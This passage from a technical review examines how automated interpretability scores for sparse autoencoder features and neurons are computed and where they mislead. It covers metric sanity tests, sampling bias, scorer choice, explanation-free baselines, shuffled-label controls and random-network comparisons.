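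When a label scores well on one method and poorly on another, the disagreement can show what is wrong with the label. A label for web addresses containing query parameters scored 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation, because the scorer could recognise a marked address but couldn't identify which part of it activated the feature. A label for words that connect clauses or indicate movement scored 0.74 on embedding and 0.04 on simulation. Most of the activating passages mentioned motion, but the scorer predicted activity on the wrong words.

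A disagreement can also come from the scoring method. A reasonable label about logical operators and conjunctions scored 0.73 on simulation, where the scorer correctly picked out "plus" in a sentence about installation costs. It scored 0.43 on embedding, which was a poor test of this label because it relies on similarity of topic, and a sentence about costs has little in common with a description of conjunctions.

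A weak scorer can add to the disagreement. On 100 features, Paulo and colleagues replaced Llama 3.1 70B with Claude 3.5 Sonnet for simulation only. Simulation's correlation with fuzzing rose from 0.69 to 0.75, and its correlation with detection rose from 0.31 to 0.38. None of the five tasks tests what a feature does to the model's output. Paulo and colleagues use a separate intervention score for that.

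### Using several scores to find the fault

In *FADE*, Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) designed four scores, each meant to reveal a different mismatch between a feature and its label. They usually used GPT-4o mini as the scorer.

- **Clarity.** The scorer writes new texts from the label, and a program checks whether they activate the feature more strongly than random text does. If $a_c$ is the activation on a text that fits the label and $a_n$ the activation on one that doesn't, the score is $|2P(a_c > a_n) - 1|$.
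- **Responsiveness.** The scorer rates existing texts as not expressing the concept, partly expressing it or clearly expressing it. After dropping the middle group, the program applies the same formula.
- **Purity.** Using the same ratings, the program ranks the texts from the strongest activation to the weakest. For each text that fits the label, it calculates what share of the texts ranked at least that high also fit. The average of these shares is the purity.
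- **Faithfulness.** The scorer judges whether changing the feature's activation makes the model write more about the concept.

Four of their examples show how the first three scores separate different faults:

| Feature and label | What is low |
|---|---|
| The feature is active on the expression "under someone's belt", but the label is "belt" | Clarity |
| The feature is active on "each" and on many unrelated words | Clarity and purity |
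| The feature has several meanings, and the label covers the main one | Purity |
| The label is too broad | Responsiveness and purity |

In the "belt" example, a model that writes new texts from the label will mostly write about belts, and those texts don't activate the feature. The other two scores stay high because the texts that strongly activate the feature do contain the word "belt". A purity score is harder to interpret because it falls both when strongly activating texts don't fit the label and when many texts that fit the label don't activate the feature.

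The absolute value in the formula allows for neurons that represent a concept by becoming less active, but it can also give a high score to a label that is backwards. In the "for" example, if the scorer rated only passages 5 and 6 as fitting the label, responsiveness would be high because the feature is inactive on both and they rank below the passages that do activate it. Purity would be only 0.25, which reveals the mistake.

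Puri and colleagues used the scores to check labels for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. The labels came from an explainer trained on descriptions that did well on simulation. Many labels with high simulation scores had low purity. Keeping only the top tenth of labels by simulation score barely improved clarity or responsiveness, and made purity worse. A label can predict activations well on the passages used for simulation and still miss the neuron's other meanings.

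The choice of score can change which SAE looks easier to label. Paulo and colleagues found that median detection scores for Gemma 2 9B rose from 0.70 with 16,000 features to 0.74 with 131,000. For Gemma 2 2B, Puri and colleagues found that the clarity of Neuronpedia's labels fell from 0.43 with 16,000 features to 0.29 with 65,000. These results don't directly contradict each other, since the models, labels and scorers all differ. But one would expect this pattern if larger SAEs have more specific features, because texts written from a label often reveal that it is slightly too broad, while random non-activating passages rarely do.

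### How much the scorer matters

A weaker scorer gives lower scores to the same labels. Paulo and colleagues report these medians:

| Scorer | Fuzzing | Detection | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.26 |

Switching from the 8B to the 70B scorer raises the fuzzing score by 0.06, twice the gain from showing the explainer 40 examples instead of 10. EleutherAI found that scores from models of different sizes correlate, so a small scorer may still be useful for ranking labels, even if its scores aren't comparable with a larger scorer's.

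Some published scores are hard to compare because different models did the scoring. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (2026) uses Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B each to score labels for its own features. A higher detection score for the 70B model could reflect better labels, clearer features or a better scorer.

Rating how strongly a text expresses a concept is harder for small models. Puri and colleagues compared several models with GPT-4o on about 288,000 ratings:

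| Scorer | Agreement when GPT-4o said "absent" | When it said "partly present" | When it said "clearly present" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 93.4% | 44.8% | 79.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, compressed to 4 bits | 88.7% | 31.5% | 92.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.0% | 14.6% | 85.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77.4% | 9.9% | 70.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 63.8% | 22.1% | 20.9% |

Llama 3.1 8B's 82% agreement rate on absent concepts still leaves many disagreements, because GPT-4o rated the concept absent about twelve times as often as clearly present. There would be about 44,000 disagreements on these texts, more than twice the number of clear examples. Some would be "partly present" ratings, which the scores leave out. Some could also be GPT-4o's mistakes, since its ratings are only a reference point.

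Even a single model doesn't always produce the same score. For 500 GPT-2 features, Chen found that the fuzzing scores stored on Neuronpedia averaged 0.864 with Gemini 2.0 Flash and 0.812 with Llama 3.1 70B. When Chen ran Llama 3.1 70B locally on rebuilt versions of the same items, the score was 0.861, nearly the same as Gemini's. In 25% of its calls, Gemma 3 27B formatted its answer in a way that the scoring program couldn't read.

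Many studies from 2026 still use small or old scorers. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini Flash for every task. Its average simulation scores for SAE features of Pythia-160M, a small language model, ranged from 0.567 to 0.705 depending on the text. These scores are far above GPT-4's 0.160 on neurons, but the difference is weak evidence about the scorers because the features, labels and passages also differ.

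*ScopeSAE* (October 2026) has GPT-4o read a feature's top activating examples, write a description and score the feature against a rubric, all in one step. This doesn't test whether the description predicts activations on text GPT-4o hasn't seen, so the score isn't comparable with a detection or simulation score.

Chen provides the most direct comparison between an old scorer and a new one. The new one, Jev, is a commercial model from 2026 that chooses among fixed answers instead of generating text. On the same 400 neurons, with the same GPT-4 labels and passages, Jev averaged 0.197 and GPT-4's simulator averaged 0.160. Jev did better on 256 of the neurons, but its average rank correlation was slightly lower (0.074 compared with 0.083). A better scorer can't raise the score much when the label is poor or the neuron has no simple meaning. On ordinary text and 49 SAE features, where the labels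 had more to describe, Jev averaged 0.331 and Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.194. Chen didn't test a current closed language model as a simulator, so these results don't show how well the strongest models of late 2026 would do.

Newer explainers usually do better on tests that use the label to write new text. *SAEExplainer* uses gpt-5.4-mini as its evaluator and measures how often texts written from a label activate the feature. In two layers each of Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, Neuronpedia's default labels, written by GPT-4o mini, scored 21% to 34%, and GPT-5's labels scored 39% to 54%. In Gemma 2 27B, however, GPT-5's labels scored slightly lower than the default ones in one layer and slightly higher in the other.

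## Choosing the metric and the non-activating examples

Researchers choose a metric and a set of test passages to turn a scorer's answers into a score, and either choice can hide a bad label. In the earlier "pet" example, "animal" had perfect recall although it was too broad, and "dog" had perfect precision although it was too narrow. Adding a few random pictures to the test might not lower the score for "animal" if none of them showed an animal.

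### Two sanity tests for a metric

Oikarinen and colleagues tested metrics by damaging correct labels and checking whether the scores fell. They treated a label as a list that marks each input 1 if it fits the label and 0 if it doesn't. The missing-labels test changes each 1 to a 0 with probability one half. This imitates a label that is too narrow, such as "black cat" for a neuron that is active on all cats. The extra-labels test changes randomly chosen 0s to 1s until the number of 1s has about doubled. This imitates a label that is too broad, such as "animal" for a neuron that is active only on dogs.

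A sound metric should give a label a lower score when either the missing-labels test or the extra-labels test damages it. Suppose a feature is active on exactly the 100 passages, out of a million, that fit its label. The missing-labels test removes about half of the 100 correct marks and adds no wrong ones. The extra-labels test keeps all 100 and adds about 100 wrong ones.

| Metric | Correct marks | Half the marks removed | Marks doubled |
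|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Precision | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| F1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Balanced accuracy | 1 | 0.75 | 0.99995 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0.99995 | 0.9999 |

Recall ignores inactive passages, so extra marks can't lower it. Balanced accuracy includes them, but 100 wrong marks among 999,900 inactive passages barely change it. If a share $\gamma$ of passages activates the feature, doubling the marks lowers balanced accuracy by $\gamma/(2(1-\gamma))$. The drop is 0.056 for a feature active on 10% of passages, but only 0.00005 for one active on 0.01%. F1 falls by a third in both cases. Most of the failures that Oikarinen and colleagues found come from this kind of imbalance, which is severe for SAE features because they are rarely active.

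### Results for 18 metrics

Oikarinen and colleagues ran the two tests on eight groups of units from image and language models, including neurons in the final layer of GPT-2 that each predict one token. A metric passed if its score fell in each test for more than 90% of the units, both in these groups and in simulations of ideal units like the one above.

They also compared the metrics on units whose meaning they already knew, such as the output neuron for one class in an image classifier. They scored every candidate label against every unit and measured how consistently the correct pairs ranked above the incorrect ones. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores about 0. The last column of the table gives the average over ten settings.

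| Metric | Score fell with missing marks | Score fell with extra marks | Ranking of known units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.877 |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | 0.867 |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | 0.841 |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | 0.814 |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | 0.814 |
| Inverse balanced accuracy | 64.2% | 99.5% | 0.809 |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | 0.804 |
| WPMI | 95.9% | 58.8% | 0.800 |
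| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% | 0.798 |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | 0.765 |
| Inverse AUC | 52.8% | 100.0% | 0.757 |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | 0.722 |
| MAD | 59.8% | 99.3% | 0.695 |
| Inverse AUPRC | 99.2% | 95.6% | 0.690 |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | 0.672 |
| Correlation, top-and-random | 87.8% | 60.3% | 0.661 |
| Spearman correlation, top-and-random | 80.0% | 59.8% | 0.342 |
| Spearman correlation | 64.1% | 49.2% | 0.085 |

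Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of inputs that both fit the label and activate the unit, divided by the number that do at least one of these. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, averages precision over different levels of recall. Cosine similarity is correlation computed without first subtracting the averages. MAD is the difference in average activation between inputs that fit the label and inputs that don't. WPMI is higher when a label fits the activating inputs and lower when it fits many inputs overall. The inverse metrics use the unit's activation to predict whether an input fits the label.

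Only correlation, cosine similarity, AUPRC, F1 and IoU pass both tests, and they also rank the known units best. Recall, balanced accuracy and AUC fail the extra-labels test, so they favour broad labels. Precision, inverse balanced accuracy, inverse AUC and MAD fail the missing-labels test and favour narrow ones. Accuracy and Spearman correlation fail both, because they depend mostly on the many inputs that neither fit the label nor activate the unit. The results for WPMI and inverse AUPRC are inconclusive.

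Most common automated scores use metrics that fail. Detection and fuzzing scores are balanced accuracies when there are equal numbers of activating and non-activating passages. Embedding and surprisal scores are AUCs, and simulation scores are usually correlations on top-and-random samples. All of these metrics favour broad labels. The clarity score in *FADE* has the opposite bias because it is an inverse AUC on a different scale.

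Random extra marks only roughly imitate a real broad label, so Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the test with broader categories from WordNet, a database of word meanings. Correlation fell for 99.6% of the neurons in an image classifier. Balanced accuracy fell for 64.5%, compared with none when the extra marks were random. It therefore detects real broad labels better than the random test suggests, but it still missed about a third of them.

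The ranking of known units shows when a biased metric does the most harm. On one image classifier, recall scored 0.999 when the candidate labels were only the classes. After the researchers added broader categories, recall fell to 0.083, while correlation fell only from 1.000 to 0.940. Recall works well when all the wrong labels are about something else, but the wrong labels a language model writes are often nearly right and slightly too broad.

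Passing the sanity tests doesn't guarantee that a metric is good. In one setting, adding 1 to every activation cut cosine similarity's ranking score from 0.90 to 0.04 and left the other metrics unchanged, which is why Oikarinen and colleagues prefer correlation. This problem affects SAE features less because their average activation is usually close to zero. The ranking is also less certain than the sanity test results, because most of the known units are output neurons and hidden features may behave differently.

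### Why top-and-random sampling hides broad labels

Correlation is the best metric in the table when the inputs are a uniform random sample, but one of the worst on top-and-random samples. For the top-and-random samples, Oikarinen and colleagues used 25 inputs from the 0.2% that activated the unit most, and 25 random ones. Extra marks lowered the correlation score for 99.9% of units on uniform samples, but for 60.3% on top-and-random samples. For GPT-2's output neurons, the share dropped from 100% to 48%.

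The reason is that the wrong marks are all on inactive inputs, so they can appear only among the 25 random ones. If wrong marks are on a share $\gamma$ of all inputs, the chance that the sample contains at least one is

$$1-(1-\gamma)^{25}$$

This gives 93% when $\gamma$ is 0.1, 22% when it is 0.01 and 2.5% when it is 0.001. In the simulations of ideal units, the score fell in 92.8%, 22.6% and 2.7% of cases. In nearly all the other cases, the correct label and the damaged one had the same marks on all 50 inputs, so any metric would have scored them the same. Oikarinen and colleagues think this bias explains why other researchers found that some of OpenAI's best-scoring neuron labels did poorly on new sentences.

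Top examples are also a poor sample of a feature's activations. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, switched off the neurons of an image classifier one at a time and measured the effect on each image. The 0.2% of images that activated a neuron most accounted for 1.5% of its total effect, and the top half accounted for 77%. A strong activation had a larger effect than an average one, but strong activations were rare. The figures would differ for SAE features, which are inactive on most inputs.

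Uniform sampling avoids both problems but is too expensive for rare features. If a feature is active in one passage out of 10,000, researchers would need a million passages to get about 100 activating ones. Scoring them would cost about $59 per feature at the price Paulo and colleagues estimated for detection with Llama 70B, compared with less than one cent for 100 passages. Researchers therefore have to oversample activating passages and correct for it afterwards.

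### What a high score means for a rare feature

Paulo and colleagues say that activating passages make up less than 0.01% of the relevant text for an SAE feature. Suppose a feature is active in one passage out of 10,000, and a scorer decides that its label fits 90% of the activating passages and 5% of the others. Balanced accuracy is the average of 0.90 and 0.95, or 0.925, which looks excellent.

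In a million natural passages, 100 activate the feature, and 90 of those fit the label. Of the 999,900 others, 49,995 also fit. Someone who used the label to predict which passages activate the feature would therefore pick 50,085 passages and be right about only 90 of them, or 0.18%.

| Metric | 100 activating and 100 random non-activating passages | One million natural passages |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.90 | 0.90 |
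| Balanced accuracy | 0.925 | 0.925 |
| Precision | 0.95 | 0.002 |
| F1 | 0.92 | 0.004 |
| Correlation | 0.85 | 0.04 |

F1 and correlation pass both sanity tests, but they also give excellent scores on the balanced sample and show the problem only when the proportions are realistic. Researchers can restore those proportions by weighting the sample. Each non-activating passage represents 9,999 passages in the million, so the five that fit the label count as 49,995. Oikarinen and colleagues say that with a proper correction of this kind, oversampling activating inputs need not fail the extra-labels test.

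The corrected figure is very uncertain, however, because it depends on a handful of passages. If the label fit none of the 100 random passages, the estimated precision would be 1. But a label that fits 3% of non-activating text would also fit none of the 100 about one time in 20, even though its true precision would be 0.3%. Precision would reach one half only if the label fit no more than about 0.009% of non-activating passages, and confirming such a low rate would take tens of thousands of random passages.

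Low precision doesn't always mean the label is wrong. A scorer that wrongly accepts 5% of unrelated passages would produce the same low precision for a perfect label, and small scorers make mistakes at least that often. It helps to read some of the accepted passages and check whether they fit the label.

### Choosing the non-activating examples

Random text rarely contains the passages that would reveal a mistake, so researchers can look for harder examples. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of non-activating examples needs more work. The table again uses the made-up feature labelled "units of measurement", which responds to length, weight and volume but not to time or temperature. It counts only the feature's strong activations.

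| Source of test passages | Example | What it can expose | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random text | Rain fell on the empty street. | A label that fits a lot of ordinary text | A label that is slightly too broad |
| Near misses that fit the label | It was minus ten degrees outside. | A label that is too broad | A label that is too narrow |
| Passages that activate a similar feature | A ticket costs 30 dollars. | A label that doesn't separate the feature from its neighbours | Mistakes on text where no similar feature is active |
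| Text generated from the label | The film lasts three hours. | A label that is too broad or simply wrong | A label that is too narrow |

**Random text** is the easiest kind of non-activating example to collect, and it is still common. Van der Ben and colleagues test each label on ten random sentences where the feature is inactive. These are enough to expose a label as vague as the earlier one about words near prepositions and articles. But ten random sentences would probably contain no unit of time or temperature, so the label "units of measurement" would get a perfect score.

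*Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) reports that automated labels tend to be too broad. The paper uses text similarity to find similar sentences on which the feature is inactive, and reports that these are more effective at proving labels wrong. A language model can also help produce counterexamples, as in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026), which tests features that supposedly track reasoning.

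How researchers select near misses affects what the score means. If they select passages that fit the label but don't activate the feature, a competent scorer will accept every one, so the label is bound to fail. Such passages can show that a label is too broad, but not how often it is wrong. To measure that, researchers can collect passages that fit the label without first checking the feature, then count how many activate it. To compare several labels for one feature, they can choose inactive passages that resemble the activating ones and use the same set for every label.

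*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* compares random text with harder non-activating examples, which are passages where the feature is inactive but another feature with a similar direction is active. For labels of randomly chosen features, the detection AUROC fell from 0.833 with random text to 0.675 with the harder examples in Gemma 2 9B, and from 0.819 to 0.675 in Llama 3.1 8B. With the same explainer and scorer, it fell by 0.08 to 0.16 in all eight models tested. The labels were the same for both kinds of example, so scores from studies that use different non-activating examples aren't comparable.

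Harder examples can also reveal differences between groups of features. In Llama 3.1 8B, labels for the 100 features whose removal did the most damage scored 0.835 on random text, close to the 0.819 for randomly chosen features. On the harder passages, the scores were 0.780 and 0.675.

A related problem is that one label can describe many features. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, analysed 722 human-labelled features from two language models and found that 101 were labelled "plural nouns". According to notes in the dataset, some of these were active in algebra or scientific text, so a more specific label was possible. Detection on ordinary text can't reveal this, because two features that share a label and are active on the same test passages get the same score.

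McCann proposes testing a label against the features that are most often active on the same text. For each of these neighbours, the scorer compares a passage that activates only the target feature with one that activates only the neighbour, and should find that the label fits the first better. A label that describes both features equally well would score about 0.5. McCann hasn't tried this on real labels and estimates that it would cost about 32 times as much as detection. A shared label isn't always a mistake, because the 101 features come from 18 different places in the two models, and a model may well represent plural nouns in several layers. The test therefore seems most useful for features within one SAE.

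When a label fails against a similar feature, the fault may be in the SAE. Tian and colleagues describe feature absorption, in which a general feature stays inactive because a more specific one is active instead. For example, a mathematics feature might not activate on algebra because the SAE has a separate algebra feature. The label "mathematics" would then be too broad to describe when the feature is active, and "mathematics, except algebra" would be accurate but odd. The odd label is better for a reader who needs to predict activations, and "mathematics" is better for one who only needs to know the concept the feature seems to represent.

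Passages generated from the label are a good test of precision, even for a rare feature, because every one is relevant. But they can't show that a label is too narrow, as the agent's label about Italian words demonstrated. If the measurement feature were labelled "centimetres", the test would never include grams or litres.

Adding ordinary text as a comparison doesn't necessarily solve this. Studies often mark only the generated passages as fitting the label, although some of the ordinary passages fit it too. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that this leaves the marks incomplete, as in the missing-labels test. Such studies therefore tend to use inverse AUC or MAD, which incomplete marks barely affect. But that insensitivity makes both metrics poor at detecting narrow labels.

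One solution is to have a scorer judge whether each passage fits the label, including the ordinary passages, instead of assuming that only the generated ones do. Another is to use generated text only to measure precision, measure recall on natural passages from the feature's whole activation range, and combine the two into an F1 score. The label "centimetres" would then have near-perfect precision but low recall, because most of the activating passages would be about other units.

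## Controls and repeat runs for automated scores

A label can get a high score for reasons unrelated to whether it is right. The way a program builds the test items may give away the answers. An SAE trained on a network that has learned nothing may score almost as well as one trained on a real model. A feature's score may also change a lot when someone repeats the run with other passages. Researchers can test for each of these problems.

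### Rules that ignore the label

An explanation-free rule answers the scoring items using only information about how a program built them, not the label or the text. If the rule does as well as the scorer, the score alone is not evidence that the label is right.

Chen tried this on 1,001 fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia, covering 500 random features of GPT-2 small. The language models that judged whether the marked tokens fit the label had an average balanced accuracy of 0.838, while a rule that only counts the marks reached 0.969.

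Counting works because the program marks the two kinds of passage differently. In an activating passage, it marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the passage's maximum. A non-activating passage has no activations, so the program marks a fixed number of tokens, $n$. This is the average number of active tokens in the activating passages, rounded up, including active tokens below the 30% threshold.

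Suppose a feature's activations in a passage are 10, 2 and 1. Only the first token gets a mark, but all three count as active. If the other activating passages are similar, every non-activating passage will have three marks. In one run for GPT-2 feature 24047, all 20 activating passages have one mark and all five non-activating passages have two. A scorer could get all 25 items right, regardless of the label, by answering "no" only when there are two marks. Across the GPT-2 runs, non-activating passages average 3.6 marks and activating ones average 1.9.

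The stored runs don't include the marks, so Chen rebuilt the runs from the scoring program's code. The items in the rebuilt runs were always in the stored order, which suggests that the marks are right too. The counting rule has an unfair advantage because it needs to know $n$. A version that guesses $n$ from the largest number of marks in the run scored 0.905. Chen found that version after looking at the data, then tested it unchanged on 500 new features, where it scored 0.902 and the language models scored 0.844.

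Position can also reveal whether a passage is activating. Neuronpedia cuts its GPT-2 passages to 17 tokens around the strongest activation, so 91.3% of activating passages peak on the ninth token. The marks in non-activating passages almost never fall there. The table compares several rules with the scorers on the same items. Fuzzing scores are balanced accuracies, and simulation scores are correlations.

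| Items | Task | Explanation-free rule | Rule's score | Scorer's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,001 runs, GPT-2 small | Fuzzing | Count the marks | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| The same runs | Fuzzing | Check the ninth token for a mark | 0.979 | 0.838 |
| 27 runs, Gemma 2 2B | Fuzzing | Count the marks | 0.981 | 0.794 |
| 400 GPT-2 neurons | Simulation | Predict 1 throughout the first five passages in the file | 0.227 | 0.160 |
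| 49 GPT-2 small features, new passages | Simulation | Predict 1 on the middle token | 0.003 | 0.331 |

The neuron comparison only shows how low 0.160 is. OpenAI's files list each neuron's five top activating passages first, but GPT-4 had no access to that order.

EleutherAI's current pipeline, delphi, has a similar problem because it marks the same position in every non-activating passage. A rule that checks this position scored 0.978 on items that Chen built with a copy of delphi's method. Detection uses no marks, which is a good reason to report it alongside fuzzing.

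### Shuffled labels

In a shuffled-label control, the scorer gets another feature's label and everything else stays the same. A scorer that relied on cues in the items rather than the label would do about as well with the wrong label as with the right one.

Chen ran the shuffled-label control on new 64-token passages in which the strongest activation could fall anywhere, to remove the position cue. All but one of the 49 features had five activating passages and five random ones. The commercial model Jev had an average simulation score of 0.331 with the right labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones, and the right label scored higher for 46 of the 49 features. Llama 3.1 8B's average fell from 0.194 to 0.019 when the labels were shuffled.

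The control also works for other tasks, such as detection, where Jev's balanced accuracy fell from 0.803 to 0.504. Paulo and colleagues ran a very similar control with random labels, which scored 0.51 on both fuzzing and detection. Those scores suggest that Llama 3.1 70B does use the label in fuzzing, even if the items contain other cues.

This control is easy to pass because a shuffled label is usually about something unrelated to the feature. It can't be used to distinguish "units of measurement" from "units of length, weight and volume". McCann's comparison with similar features is a much stricter test.

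Anyone who makes new passages also has to recompute the activations, which is easy to get wrong. GPT-2, for example, needs a special token at the start of the text. The recomputed activations had a median correlation of 0.082 with Neuronpedia's when Chen left the token out, and 0.978 when it was included.

### Finding the right passages or the right words

A simulation score can come from recognising which passages activate the feature, from recognising which words do so within a passage, or from both. Chen separates the two parts with this formula:

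$$r = r_w\sqrt{(1-s)(1-\hat s)} + r_b\sqrt{s\,\hat s}$$

Here $r_w$ is the correlation between true and predicted activations after subtracting each passage's own average from both, and $r_b$ is the correlation between the true and predicted passage averages. The share $s$ is the fraction of the variation in true activations that lies between passages, and $\hat s$ is the same fraction for the predictions. The first term is the credit for finding the right words within passages, and the second is the credit for finding the right passages.

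In the earlier "for" example, the label named the right word but the wrong context, and it scored 0.52. The predicted averages for the eight passages are unrelated to the true ones, so $r_b$ is 0 and the whole score comes from within passages. A scorer that predicted 1 on every word of the four activating passages and 0 everywhere else would score 0.29 without distinguishing active words from inactive ones within a passage. That score would come entirely from differences between passages.

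A scorer that only knew each passage's true average activation would score exactly $\sqrt{s}$, which averages 0.288 on the top-and-random samples for OpenAI's neurons. GPT-4 scored well below that, at 0.160, so it could have got its score without finding any of the right words. On the new passages, Jev's 0.331 splits into 0.285 within passages and 0.045 between them, which is much better evidence that Jev found some of the right words.

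A label that names the right topic deserves credit for finding the right passages. But a label such as "the word 'for' before a length of time" describes specific words, and only the within-passage part tests whether the scorer can find them. That part isn't sufficient either, because a label with the wrong context can still do well on it, as the "for" example shows.

### How much the cues matter

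Chen proposes counting a score as evidence about a label only if it beats the best explanation-free rule on the same items and the score with a shuffled label does not beat that rule. The stored fuzzing runs fail the first condition. That doesn't mean the scorers used cues such as the number of marks. A scorer could ignore that number, judge every marked word against the label, and still score lower than a rule that counts marks.

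To test this, Chen gave each non-activating passage the marks of an activating one, so that neither the number nor the position of the marks could distinguish the two kinds of passage. The two rules' scores fell to about 0.5, but Llama 3.1 70B's score changed by only 0.001 from its original 0.861. This scorer had apparently relied on the words rather than the marks. It therefore seems more useful to remove the cues than to require scorers to beat a rule that uses them.

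Other scorers may be more susceptible. Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted activating passages 24 percentage points less often when the ninth token was unmarked. Llama's acceptance rate fell by only about 4 points on the same passages, which suggests that Gemini's drop was not simply due to harder passages. Neither model seemed to use the number of marks.

A scorer trained on this kind of data can learn to make predictions without using the label. Chen trained a small model to predict activations on the stored passages and got an average correlation of 0.526 on new features. The same model trained with every label left blank still reached 0.438.

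None of this shows that published rankings are wrong. Jev ranked the 49 features similarly on the stored and new passages, with a Spearman correlation of 0.73, and a test Chen planned in advance didn't show that the cues reorder features. This is only weak reassurance, because it is unclear whether the test would catch a real reordering. When Chen planted an artificial position cue, the scores rose but the ranking barely changed.

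Comparisons between SAEs are just as unsettled. Paulo and colleagues reported a fuzzing score 0.03 higher for a 131,000-feature SAE of Gemma 2 9B than for a 16,000-feature one. In Chen's run, the larger SAE scored slightly lower, with or without the cues, but the difference was within the margin of error. Removing the cues changed the gap by only 0.004.

Passage length had the clearest practical effect. Jev averaged 0.478 on the stored 17-token passages, compared with 0.331 on the 64-token ones. In a follow-up that varied length and centring separately, shorter passages raised the score by 0.084 and centring made almost no difference. Simulation scores from passages of different lengths therefore aren't comparable, even when the items contain no cues.

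### Random networks

A label can predict a feature's activations well even if it describes nothing the model learned. To see how often this might happen, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on random versions of the same models, in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*.

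They made the random versions in three ways. The first used the models' weights from before training. The second replaced all the trained weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance. The third did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token at the input and output. As a control, they also fed the trained model a new random embedding every time a token appeared. Llama 3.1 70B then labelled and scored 100 features from each SAE.

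In the largest model, the fuzzing results for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control was close to chance. But in the smallest models, the random versions scored lower. Scores also changed little with SAE quality. On the 1-billion-parameter model, very small SAEs got similar label scores even though they reconstructed the activations much less accurately.

The examples suggest why labels for a random network's features can score well. A word still has a consistent representation in such a network, so an SAE can find features that respond to particular words. One feature was active on "papers", and another was active on "Stark" in both "Starkville" and "Tony Stark". A high score for the label "the word 'papers'" is correct because the label predicts when its feature is active, but the score is not evidence that the network had learned something about papers.

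Heap and colleagues found that a second measure did separate the trained networks from the random ones. They calculated the entropy of each feature's activation over different tokens, which is low when one token accounts for most of the activation. Entropy rose in the later layers of the trained models but not in the random ones. Only the trained model had features that were active on many different tokens and had labels that scored well. Researchers hope to find such features, but an average fuzzing score doesn't show whether a model has any.

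A more favourable reading of the results is that the SAE may be correctly describing the simple transformation a random network still applies to its input. Language may also be sparse itself, since most words and topics are rare, and random networks may preserve or even strengthen that sparsity. Heap and colleagues found some support for both possibilities in small artificial examples, but didn't establish which one explains the language-model results.

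Earlier studies had found a clearer difference between trained and random models. Bricken and colleagues could tell trained one-layer models from random ones by their label scores, and SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that chess is different because useful concepts, such as a knight fork, aren't necessarily rare. They don't claim that SAEs find nothing in trained models, and their result is about averages, so it doesn't cast doubt on any particular label.

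### Random features in a trained model

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised part of the SAE. An SAE has an encoder, which calculates how active each feature is, and a decoder, which contains the feature directions. They trained three restricted versions:

- **Frozen decoder.** The feature directions stay at their random starting values.
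- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The directions can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values.
- **Frozen encoder.** The encoder's weights stay random, and training adjusts only the decoder and the threshold for each feature to become active.

The restricted SAEs scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. They also reproduced a similar share of the variation in the model's activations (0.79, compared with 0.85). The main experiments used Gemma 2 2B. The interpretability scores came from a single training run, so the true gap could be larger or smaller than 0.03.

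The SAE can still learn under both restrictions. With a frozen decoder, it can learn when each feature should be active, which is what most labels describe. With a soft-frozen decoder, each direction can also turn by up to 37 degrees. This leaves a lot of room for learning, because two random directions in the 2,304-dimensional space used here are almost always close to perpendicular. High label scores for these two versions therefore aren't necessarily mistakes.

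The frozen encoder's scores are harder to explain, because its features respond to random directions. But these directions are in a trained model's activations, which may be similar for related texts, so even a random direction might pick out related texts. It is safest to conclude that a high average score doesn't show that the SAE found the model's own features.

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether SAEs that reconstruct data well also find its true features, using synthetic data with 3,200 known features, about 20 of them active at a time. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, four types of SAE each reproduced about 71% of the variation. Three of them found only 7% to 9% of the true features, nearly all of them common ones, and the fourth found 43%. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that an SAE has found the true features, so its features still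 need to be checked.

### Whether the score repeats

Even a score that depends on the label may change from one run to the next. Van der Ben and colleagues measured this for about 250 features per experiment in each of two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They kept the scorer the same and changed one other part of the procedure at a time: the passages, the source of the text, the explainer or the wording of the label.

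The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

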